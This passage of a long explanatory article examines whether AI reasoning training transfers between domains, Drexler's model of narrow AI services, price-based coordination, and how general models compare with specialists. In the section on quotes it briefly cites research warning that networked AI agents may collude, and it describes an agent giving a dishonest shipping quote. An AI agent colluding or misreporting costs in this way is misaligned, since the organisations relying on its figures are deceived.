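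The gains on puzzles have a similar weakness. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to deduce who lives in which house, the base model, which had only been through pretraining, went from 0.3% to 21% after maths training. The "instruct" version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, scored 31.5% before any extra maths training and about 30% afterwards, so most of the base model's improvement probably came from following the instructions better. The puzzles about liars give better evidence of transfer, because the instruct version also improved on them, from 10% to about 25%.

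The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. With the same problems but science first, it scored 78% and 25%. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored only 64% in logic, its most recent subject, while a model trained on logic alone scored 88%.

Training on the subjects together avoided most of this damage. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic, compared with 83%, 38% and 88% for models trained on only that subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues likewise found that training on all six domains together worked about as well as training on the target domain alone, and sometimes better. However, their mixed model trained on as many problems from each domain as the single-domain models did, so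 it had six times as much training data in total.

Training on harder problems in one field can also make a model worse in another. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced ordinary maths problems with mostly hard ones, the model's score on the AIME, a maths competition, rose from 16% to 22%, but its score on an easy coding test fell from 82% to 73%.

### Copying solutions or earning rewards

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics and found that most did not carry their gains into other fields. Models trained with rewards did better outside mathematics than those trained to copy worked solutions.

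The audited models differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. Some learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model, while another received rewards for right answers. The best imitating version raised its average maths score from 28% to 50%, and the rewarded version reached 54%. The two differed far more on four tests of everyday language abilities outside reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation. The average score on these tests fell from 46% to 21% with imitation and rose to 53% with rewards.

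A likely reason is that copying pushes a model towards somebody else's wording, while reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model wrote itself. Huan and colleagues found that copying changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did, including on questions unrelated to mathematics.

To compare models, they devised a Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on maths tests)

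If a model's maths scores rise by 50% and its scores elsewhere rise by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means the model improved in maths and got worse elsewhere.

The size of the index can be very misleading. One of the copying models scored 741.5 on other kinds of reasoning, although it got worse on two of the four tests. Almost all of that figure comes from a single planning test, on which the untrained model scored 10.7% and the trained one 69.3%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model on the same test. With that starting score, the index would be about 20. Probably the untrained model could already plan fairly well, and something about the original test set-up hid it.

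### The same problems, opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model of similar size from Google, on the same 48,000 maths problems. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On GPQA, Qwen's score rose from 42% to 47% while Gemma's fell from 38% to 36%. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 31% to 23% while Gemma's rose from 43% to 53%. Both models also did somewhat worse on two safety tests.

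A few of those eight differences are tiny. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been through pretraining. Qwen gained 12 points on the main maths test, and Gemma gained only 2. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model family and how much from the earlier training. But it would clearly be a mistake to assume that transfer in one model will also appear in the next.

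Results can differ even for the same model. Huan and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B-Base for solving maths problems, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues did the same with problems from the same collection. The model's score on detecting made-up claims rose from 36% to 41% in the earlier experiment but fell from 36% to 29% in the later one. The earlier model also got much better at AIME, a maths competition, so the amount or details of training may explain the difference.

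Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why transfer can go either way. They treat answering as two steps, in which the model chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on one subject changes how often the model chooses each strategy, and the change spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. With one training problem and two strategies, their result comes down to this:

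new odds on problem B = old odds on B × (factor by which the odds on A changed)^c

The number c measures how much two problems overlap in the model's internal description of them. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time and tries cases one by one the other half. Maths training raises its use of algebra to 90%, which changes the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. On another problem with c = 0.5, the odds become the square root of 9, or 3:1, so the model uses algebra 75% of the time. Its chance of picking the right strategy therefore rises from 50% to 75% if the new problem needs algebra, but falls to 25% if the problem needs trying cases.

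The theory simplifies a great deal, but Qwen's answers are consistent with it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before maths training with 16 after it. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model used three approaches before training and the same one all 16 times afterwards. Whether this narrowing helps or hurts in a new subject depends on whether the favoured approach is the right one there.

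### Had pretraining already taught it?

The main rival explanation is that these models had already learned how to solve problems in the second field during pretraining, which covered mathematics, code and science. Later training in almost any field could then have prompted them to use that knowledge. If so, a model that improves at science after maths training hasn't carried a mathematical skill into science.

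This would explain which subjects gain. Mathematics, code and science are plentiful on the web, while zebra puzzles are presumably rarer. Yang and colleagues suggest this explanation, as do Cheng, Hao and colleagues, but only as a hypothesis, since neither group measured how much of each subject was in the models' pretraining data.

Stronger evidence comes from studies, cited by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, in which models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The effect was often large in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Stojanovski and colleagues found that training on the same kinds of generated maths problems added 9.7 points to a Qwen model's score on a standard maths benchmark, but only 1.1 to that of a similar-sized Llama model from Meta. If the problems themselves had taught the skill, we might expect the two models to improve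 by more similar amounts.

Another test is to give the model many attempts at each problem before it is trained. If its chance of solving a problem is p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, that is about 47% for 64 attempts and almost certain for 1,024. On the 2024 AIME, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that Qwen solved 16% of problems on the first attempt and 90% within 1,024 attempts before maths training. After training, the figures were 33% and 83%. Training made the model succeed more often on the first attempt, but did not increase the number of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts.

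That last result is weaker than it looks. The gap between 90% and 83% is two problems out of 30. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given problem in 1,024 attempts. On the 2025 AIME, the trained model solved more problems than the untrained one within the same number of attempts.

Some results are harder to explain as knowledge the model already had. The untrained Qwen rarely succeeded on BoxNet, a planning task from Reasoning Gym. It solved 34% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, and 51% after training on mathematics alone. Cheng, Huang and colleagues point out that the model still need not have learned a new strategy. A strategy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used would probably not appear in 1,024 attempts, but training could make it common enough to appear.

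They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers is a small sample, so a strategy that the untrained model used 5% of the time would be missing from it 44% of the time.

Models can probably learn new skills from this kind of training when they practise the skill itself. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on a mixture that included zebra puzzles, and these models solved puzzles that the untrained ones couldn't solve even after many attempts. This is learning within a domain, so it isn't evidence of transfer between domains.

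The rival explanation seems to account for most of the gains in mathematics and a good part of those in science, but it doesn't explain where the models got their knowledge. Reading mathematics during pretraining may have made them better at chemistry, and these experiments can't detect that because they start with models that are already pretrained. A direct test would pretrain two models from scratch on the same text, but replace the mathematics with other material for one of them. That would take far more computing than the experiments described here. Cheng, Hao and colleagues already needed about three days on 160 processors for each of their main models.

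### What small models leave unknown

The largest model any of these groups trained has 32 billion parameters, and most have between 3 and 14 billion. Every experiment includes Qwen models, which is a weakness because Qwen responds unusually to this training. The leading commercial models get far more training on many more subjects, and their developers don't publish the parameters or a full list of the data. Outsiders can test these models, but they can't retrain a copy with mathematics left out of the data to see which abilities it would lose.

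It's unclear whether results from small models carry over to larger ones. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found very similar patterns of transfer at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which suggests that size doesn't change which subjects gain. But size did affect the results of training on AIME, where the trained 7-billion model fell behind its untrained version once both had more than 64 attempts, while the trained 32-billion model stayed ahead throughout. A larger model might gain abilities from training that a small one can't, possibly including abilities in subjects it hasn't practised.

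### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and some people infer from this that training transfers between fields. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this tendency with rank correlations. A value of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations for all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks. He compares this with the "g factor" in psychology, a single measure that summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

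Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same tendency using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The resulting sum had positive weights for all the major benchmarks and accounted for about half of the variation.

The scores would look much the same if training in one subject did nothing for the others, so they don't show that models have a single underlying ability that training in any subject improves. Suppose a developer releases a model every year and has separate teams preparing training data for law and for chemistry, and neither team's work helps the other's subject. If the law scores are 30, 50 and 70 and the chemistry scores are 20, 40 and 60, the correlation is perfect, but only because the developer paid for work on both subjects.

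AI developers train models on many subjects at once because customers want models that can do many things. The range of release dates also inflates the correlations between benchmark scores. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that rankings may differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Epoch AI calls a world "deep" if a single ability underlies the others, and "contingent" if developers must work on each ability separately. It finds modest evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component of the scores. Models that rank high on this component are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, and the benefit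 apparently didn't extend to advanced mathematics. The component is only borderline statistically significant, so this evidence is inconclusive.

Developers' spending may be better evidence. They invest heavily in specialised training data for individual industries, which would be strange if practice in one subject improved performance in all the others. Still, they might do this even if transfer were strong, since direct practice usually works better. The obvious test is whether generally strong models also do well on a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for, but outsiders don't know which skills those are.

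### Training one model on several sciences

Language models learn about science mostly from text. The astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, argues that this isn't enough and that researchers should train a single "polymathic" model on measurements and simulations from across the natural sciences. Most current scientific models cover one domain, as AlphaFold does with protein shapes. Ho thinks a broader model could apply data on laboratory plasmas to stars, or fluid dynamics to the climate.

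She expects transfer because different sciences study systems that obey the same laws. A falling apple and an orbiting planet produce very different data, but Newton's equations describe both. A model trained on both kinds of data might learn the shared rule and then need fewer examples in a third field. This is plausible for physics, where laws such as the conservation of energy hold everywhere. It's less obvious what a model could learn from galaxies that would help with the immune system.

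Ho proposes a test much like the one for language models. Researchers would pretrain a model on domain A, train it on domain B, and compare it with a model that used the same total computing power on B alone. This is a demanding comparison because pretraining on A must help more than extra training on B would. The broader model would have its best chance where data on B are scarce. If a field has only 1,000 simulations, a specialist model soon learns all it can from them, and extra computing power is better used elsewhere.

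According to Ho, small and some medium-sized tests in fluid dynamics have shown that pretraining on simulations of biological fluids or oceans makes a model better at fluids in aerodynamics or astrophysics. She gives no figures, and she founded Polymathic AI, a collaboration that builds such models, so she is hardly neutral. These fields also share much of their mathematics, so gains between them, though useful to engineers, don't show whether a model could gain from sciences with less in common.

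Ho also acknowledges that researchers have no good measure of how much knowledge one discipline contributes to another. She suggests, among other things, charting which data sets improve performance on which others and using the chart to choose what to add next. Assembling the data would be a large job, because every instrument and simulation has its own format and the numbers often make no sense without a record of how scientists collected them.

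Language models currently provide better figures on breadth. Cheng, Hao and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, with one that another group had trained from the same starting point, mainly on mathematics. The broad model had the higher average over 17 benchmarks, 54% against 48%, largely because the mathematical model did badly at tasks such as zebra puzzles, where it scored under 1%. But the mathematical model scored higher on AIME, by 47.5% to 35%, and also on GPQA, by 56% to 51%, although only the broad model had been trained on science questions. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the two models had different amounts and kinds of training data, but it suggests that a model can sometimes gain more in science from extra mathematics than from a modest amount of science.

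## Could several narrow systems working together do the same?

When a broad model and a specialist each do better on some tests, a company could keep both and send each question to whichever handles it better. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, built a theory of advanced AI on roughly this idea. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that many specialised systems could together do everything people expect of AGI, so nobody would need to build one machine that does it all.

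### Drexler's AI services

Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or predicting the properties of a molecule. Some services would manage others, and some would develop new ones. Drexler counts the whole collection as a general intelligence because it could keep acquiring new abilities with no obvious limit.

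Drexler starts with how people organise work. No engineer knows everything needed to run a chemical company, so the company employs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and sales staff. They can learn their jobs separately and at the same time, because each body of knowledge depends little on the others. He thinks this would still hold for machines without human limits, since merging a chemist's daily work with an accountant's would gain very little. He treats management as a speciality too, because coordinating a chemical plant takes only a little of what the chemists know.

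The answer depends on what it takes to coordinate the systems. A collection of narrow systems can include coordination if that is just one more narrow skill, but if it requires a broad understanding of every field, the system doing the coordinating is itself general.

Drexler cites a 2017 translation network as evidence that machines also benefit from dividing labour. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of the network's thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts all began with the same design but came to specialise in different features of language during training. However, the developers trained them together, on one task, inside one network. The example therefore shows that a single system can gain from having specialised parts, but it does not show that separately built systems can replace a single system.

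A large collection also needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a long list of numbers, with similar things getting similar lists. The lists work like coordinates on a map, where each service covers an area. A request to translate a Dutch contract would land near the legal translation service and far from the weather forecasts. Searching such a map is fast. One method Drexler cites finds the 100 nearest points among more than ten million in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba has used it to recommend products. If a request lands in an area that no service covers, a slower and more expensive service trains a new system to cover it.

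This partly answers the worry that the subtraction test left open, that narrow systems cover only the domains somebody thought of. *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* also doubts that adaptability requires generality, noting that bacteria are the most adaptable organisms we know but not the most general. But bacteria adapt largely by dying in enormous numbers, so they are a poor model for handling an unforeseen emergency.

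The map helps less with recombination, because it directs each request to the services most similar to that request, and the links people miss often join things that don't look alike. In 1985, a request for a Raynaud's treatment might have been placed fairly near fish oil on the map, but probably no nearer to it than to many other substances.

### Dividing the work and sharing the cost

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* (CAIS is the abbreviation for Drexler's model). Ngo finds it plausible that specialised services will replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system can do them all. But he doubts that all work divides neatly, and gives writing the reply as an example. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, kept revising it as he wrote, and drew on broad background knowledge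 throughout. It's hard to say how an "understanding service" and an "essay-writing service" would divide this work, or what they would need to send each other.

Ngo accepts that a capable system may well have parts. But he objects to requiring people to specify what each part does and how the parts connect, because systems that learn their own internal divisions had already beaten hand-designed ones on fairly simple tasks. He also argues that a single system would probably be more efficient, because people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks.

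Ngo also thinks that combining modules to do something new takes a broad understanding of the world. He guesses that Drexler would say the coordinator could be made of narrow services too. If so, they disagree about how well such a coordinator would compete with a single, undivided system. People could only settle that by building both.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, makes a case for general models based on cost. Drexler had said little about foundation models, which developers pretrain once on broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. In the post's hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a developer could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. For a single task, the two approaches cost the same. For 100 tasks, starting from scratch each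 time would cost $100 trillion, while using the general model would cost about $1.1 trillion.

The numbers are hypothetical, but the argument against training every narrow system from scratch is good. It is a weaker argument against using narrow systems, which remain cheaper to run. After adapting a model, a company will want to shrink it to what the task requires, and translation probably requires much less than running a company does.

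Drexler accepted much of this four years after the report, in a follow-up also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakens his argument that a single general system would be more complex than a collection of services, though he doesn't think it settles the matter. He added that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role.

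People still disagree about whether AI has become modular or has concentrated in a few general models. In the discussion under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one commenter argued that AI could have become modular but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. The reply was that human assistants can be highly general too, and human labour is still divided into separate jobs. Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* maintains that systems with several components have become dominant. Drexler is judging his own forecast, however, and both sides can cite the same products as evidence, since many of the components are versions of the same few general models.

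### Two vaccines and a shipping quote

An invented example shows how much narrow systems can do by exchanging numbers. A health agency can buy either of two equally effective vaccines. Vaccine A has to be shipped frozen and vaccine B doesn't.

| Cost per dose | Making it | Shipping it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Vaccine B | 13 | 2 | 15 |

A production system that minimises manufacturing cost alone picks A, and the agency pays 18 a dose. A system that plans production and shipping together picks B, and the agency pays 15. But two narrow systems also reach B if the logistics system quotes its shipping costs, 8 for A and 2 for B, and the production system adds them to its manufacturing costs. The production system needs only those two numbers, not any data about freezers or lorries.

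This works because somebody already knew that the choice of vaccine affects the cost of shipping, and arranged for the quotes. Now suppose that shaking turns B cloudy. The cloudiness is harmless, but nurses in districts with rough roads throw the cloudy doses away, which wastes a quarter of all doses. Each usable dose of B then costs 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20, so A is the better choice. The chemists know that shaking clouds the liquid, the transport planners know which roads are rough, and the nurses know what they throw away, but no one quotes a price for cloudiness because no one has thought of it as a cost.

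Once people know about an interaction, they can quantify it and leave the rest to narrow systems, but somebody has to notice it first. A general system would have to notice it too. It could read about vaccine chemistry, roads and clinics and still miss the connection, just as the students failed to apply the fortress story to the tumour even though they had everything they needed. A spreadsheet can add 13 and 2, so any advantage a general system has here comes from spotting the interaction.

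### What prices can carry

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case for coordinating by price in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued against central planning on the grounds that no planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. In his best-known example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises, so manufacturers everywhere use less of it or switch to something else. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

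In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that general abilities may first appear in a network of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools), none of which is general by itself. They call this a "patchwork AGI". Because businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough, a market of specialists would develop, and the agents could hand tasks to one another or buy skills they lack.

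Hayek's argument only partly supports the narrow systems. The price of tin rises because some buyer or seller has noticed the shortage and acted on it. A price can convey what somebody knows, without revealing the reason, but not what nobody has noticed, such as the cost of cloudy vaccine.

Mathematicians have turned coordination by price into algorithms called decomposition methods, which split a large planning problem into smaller ones for separate solvers. George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published an influential one in 1960. In a simple version, a coordinator sets a price for a shared resource, and each solver calculates how much to use at that price. The coordinator then raises the price if total demand exceeds the supply and lowers it if demand falls short.

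Suppose a vaccine store and a food store share 10 units of freezer space. Using x units is worth 20x − x² to the vaccine store, and using y units is worth 16y − y² to the food store. Each keeps adding space until a little more would be worth only its price, p, which gives:

x = (20 − p) / 2 and y = (16 − p) / 2

At a price of 4, the stores request 8 and 6 units, which is more than the freezer can hold. At 10, they request 5 and 3, which leaves space empty. At 8, they request 6 and 4, which exactly fills the freezer. This division has the highest possible total value, 132, compared with 130 for an equal split. The coordinator finds it without seeing either store's formula.

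Prices reach the joint optimum here because each extra unit of space is worth less than the one before, and because the stores affect each other only through the space they share. The stores also answer honestly, and they have time for several rounds before anything changes.

The method can fail when customers want all or nothing. Suppose one customer needs 6 units of freezer space and would pay up to 66, or 11 a unit. Two others need 5 units each and would pay up to 50 each, or 10 a unit. The best plan is to serve the two smaller customers, which is worth 100, but no single price per unit leads to it. Any price low enough for them also attracts the larger customer, and together the three want 16 units, more than the freezer holds. At a price between 10 and 11, only the larger customer remains, and the plan is worth 66.

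The factory and power line stuck on the coast are a similar case, though the two parties can still find the cheaper inland sites by exchanging the costs of every combination. Two choices with two options each make only four combinations, but 20 such choices make over a million. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, reads Drexler as arguing that tasks aren't lumpy, so they can be broken up into many narrow ones. Where tasks are lumpier, separate systems have to exchange much more information than a price.

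Quotes can also be dishonest. A haulier with idle freezer lorries could quote 4 for shipping vaccine A, so that A looks cheaper at 14 than B at 15, and add the other 4 later. Putting both systems under one owner would remove the motive, but many of the interactions people care about are between organisations. Tomašev and colleagues list collusion and failures of coordination among the dangers of agent networks, and much of their proposal concerns market rules to prevent them.

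### General models against specialists

A collection of narrow systems is only attractive if each system performs its own task well. Researchers have compared general and specialised AI directly in several fields, and which performs better seems to depend on the kind of data the field uses.

In medicine, general language models quickly caught up with specialised ones. Med-PaLM 2, a language model Google adapted for medical questions, scored 86.5% in 2023 on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft scored 90.2% with GPT-4, a general model, without further training. They showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it answer each question several times with the options in a different order, and took the most common answer. But the two models came from different companies and may have differed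 in size and training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of specialisation itself.

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Daniel Jeong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing medical language models against the general models they were built from. With three worked examples in the instructions, the medical versions did better in about 12% of comparisons, worse in about 38%, and tied in the rest. The extra medical training mostly failed to help, even within medicine.

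The results in finance were similar. Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model, BloombergGPT, on text that was about half financial. Within months, Xianzhi Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of a set of questions about company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT. But GPT-4 was much worse at picking out names in financial agreements than a small program trained for that task. Both fields now have newer models, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact figures.

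The results of specialised and general systems are closer in competition mathematics. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold, working from the ordinary wording within the 4.5 hours that contestants get. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs a computer can check, also solved five of the six problems that year.

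Gemini was partly specialised for that contest. Google had given this version extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to learn from, and some tips on tackling Olympiad problems. This fits Drexler's later remark that general models make specialisation easier.

Systems trained on weather data still lead in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's GenCast was trained on four decades of weather data and, according to a 2024 *Nature* paper, beat the leading physics-based forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI system alongside its physics-based one. Some breadth helps even in this field. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, is first trained on many kinds of weather and climate data, and its developers then adapt it to predict air pollution, ocean waves or the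 tracks of tropical storms.

This is probably because medicine and finance exams test knowledge that people have written down, and a general model was trained on most of it. Forecasting tomorrow's air pressure over the Atlantic requires learning from measurements, and a model trained mostly on text has seen few of them. Each of these tests also stays within a single field, so the results indicate how good each system in a collection would be, but not whether the collection would find links between fields.

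### AlphaFold and GNoME

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names AlphaFold in structural biology and GNoME in materials science as narrow systems that could transform their fields. Google DeepMind built both.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 compares a chain with related chains from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. AlphaFold 2 combines these clues with patterns from the many thousands of shapes scientists had already measured. In 2020 it far outperformed its rivals in a contest to predict shapes that had been measured but not yet published. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize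 in Chemistry.

General language models of AlphaFold's time could do nothing comparable. Training them on more biology papers would probably not have helped much, because the papers don't describe protein shapes that nobody has measured. AlphaFold combines ideas from evolution, geometry and machine learning, but its designers made that connection.

GNoME searches for new crystals. It proposes candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates the energy of each one. A simulation based on quantum physics checks the promising candidates, and the network is then trained on the results for the next round. A crystal counts as stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other known compounds. In 2023 its developers reported 2.2 million new structures, including about 380,000 that looked the most stable, and said that other laboratories had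 independently made 736 of them.

Jones takes GNoME as an early sign that AI can find combinations that people would struggle to see. But the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined its list of crystals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper.

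One technical problem is disorder. GNoME's simulated crystals give each element its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two similar elements share the same positions at random. A "new" crystal with the elements in separate positions may therefore turn out to be a known disordered one when it is made in the laboratory. The same issue affected the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley whose team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

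The critics could be right about this even if GNoME estimates energies very well. It searched for low energy because its developers had given it that goal, much as the production system picked vaccine A because it counted only manufacturing costs. Chemists also care whether a material is new, whether anyone can make it, and whether it is useful. Developers can now build some of those criteria into the next narrow system, but it took people with wider knowledge to point out that they were missing.

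### A general model with narrow tools

A general model can also use narrow systems as tools, which may be the most important case in practice. The developer gives a language model a list of available programs with a description of each. To use one, the model writes its name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software then runs the program and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model continues. Tomašev and colleagues think that shared standards for such exchanges, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, may matter as much to the rise of general abilities as improvements in the individual agents.

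In one example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, a second finds market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results. No single agent could have produced the report. But any financial analyst already knows how these tasks are connected, so the example doesn't show that the group would find an unfamiliar connection.

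ChemCrow, a system of this kind that Andres Bran and colleagues described in 2024, connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools for jobs such as planning a synthesis or checking whether a substance is dangerous. With access to a robotic laboratory, it planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Expert chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 alone, which lacked facts that the tools supplied. A language model that graded the same answers rated GPT-4's higher, apparently because they were fluent and looked complete.

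Dividing a task into roles can help even when the same model plays all of them. In 2025, Nori and colleagues had one language model play several doctors, who proposed diagnoses, challenged them and tracked the cost of tests. On 304 difficult published cases, the panel did about as well as the best model working alone, but its tests cost roughly 70% less. A more expensive version diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Practising doctors averaged 20%, though they had to work without colleagues or reference books.

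*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises experiments by Riedl and colleagues in which groups of language models showed signs of knowing more together than any member did alone. The groups performed well only when their members shared a goal and contributed different things. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that an operator could give a group new abilities by improving how its agents communicate and divide up tasks, without changing the agents themselves. In this model, however, the number of different roles a group can sustain depends on how capable its members are. Crude agents can fill the roles of coder and reviewer but not those of a whole organisation.

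Drexler can reasonably count these arrangements as versions of his services, since each part has a bounded job. But the part that reads the request, chooses the tools and judges the results is usually a general model, as Ngo predicted. A collection that relies on a general model for coordination doesn't show that narrow systems are enough, though it does show that a general system can use fewer resources by leaving tasks such as protein or weather prediction to other systems.

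Researchers could test how much the general model contributes by comparing it with a program that uses fixed rules to pass results between the same narrow tools. The two should do about equally well on problems like the original vaccine choice, where people have already specified the interactions. Problems like the cloudy doses would be more informative, because all the facts are available somewhere but nobody has told either the model or the program that they are related.

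## Have AI models found connections in mathematics that experts had missed?

The cloudy vaccine doses are an invented example, and for years people wondered why language models hadn't produced real ones. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this in an interview with a scientist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*. He said the models had memorised almost everything people have written down, yet hadn't made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Swanson had done something similar for Raynaud's with a database and no medical training.

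In 2026, AI models began to find connections that experts had missed in mathematics, where a proof can settle whether a proposed connection holds. These cases also help show which explanations for the earlier lack of discoveries were right.

### Why had models found so little?

One explanation is that nobody had asked the models for such connections. The blogger behind the Marginal Revolution post joked in 2023 that the models had already made them and "we just haven't asked them", but later found this less clear. A chatbot answers the question it gets, so a doctor who asks one how to treat Raynaud's will probably get the standard treatments rather than a list of everything that makes blood less viscous.

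In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks that models lack two abilities people have. A model's parameters usually stay frozen after training, so it can't learn from its own failed attempts, and Gwern knows of no one unable to form new memories who has produced major new ideas. Models also do nothing between requests, whereas people keep thinking when they aren't working on anything in particular and can have an idea about something they haven't considered for years.

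Gwern suggests imitating this with a "day-dreaming loop". A program would pick two stored ideas at random and prompt a model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model would judge whether each connection was new, coherent and useful. The program would store the good ones to combine with other ideas in later rounds.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't form new explanatory hypotheses, which is different from spotting a pattern or working out what follows from known facts. Einstein formed one when he explained gravity as the curving of space and time. Even if Zahavy is right, a model could still join two known results, because the pieces already exist.

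Sorting good connections from bad ones may also cost too much. Gwern guesses that background searching could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and few customers would pay that for an occasional insight.

### Fifty million pairs

Suppose a program covers 10,000 topics. They form about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2). If 1 pair in 100,000 contains an idea worth testing, there are about 500 such pairs.

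Now suppose an automatic filter passes every good pair but also passes 1% of the others. It passes about 500,000 worthless pairs along with the 500 good ones, so only about 1 in 1,000 of the pairs that pass is good. If an expert needs an hour to assess each pair that passes, the work would take 250 experts one year.

When good pairs are this rare, a filter that wrongly passes 1% of bad pairs is far too inaccurate. For half of the pairs it flags to be good, it could wrongly pass only about 1 in 100,000 bad ones.

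In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do the final check. False proofs will fail if people have set up the check correctly, so wrong ideas that reach this stage use computing time but not an expert's time. This gives models a large advantage in mathematics compared with almost any other subject.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ten points in a row, each one unit from the next, give nine pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because a typical point has four partners at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

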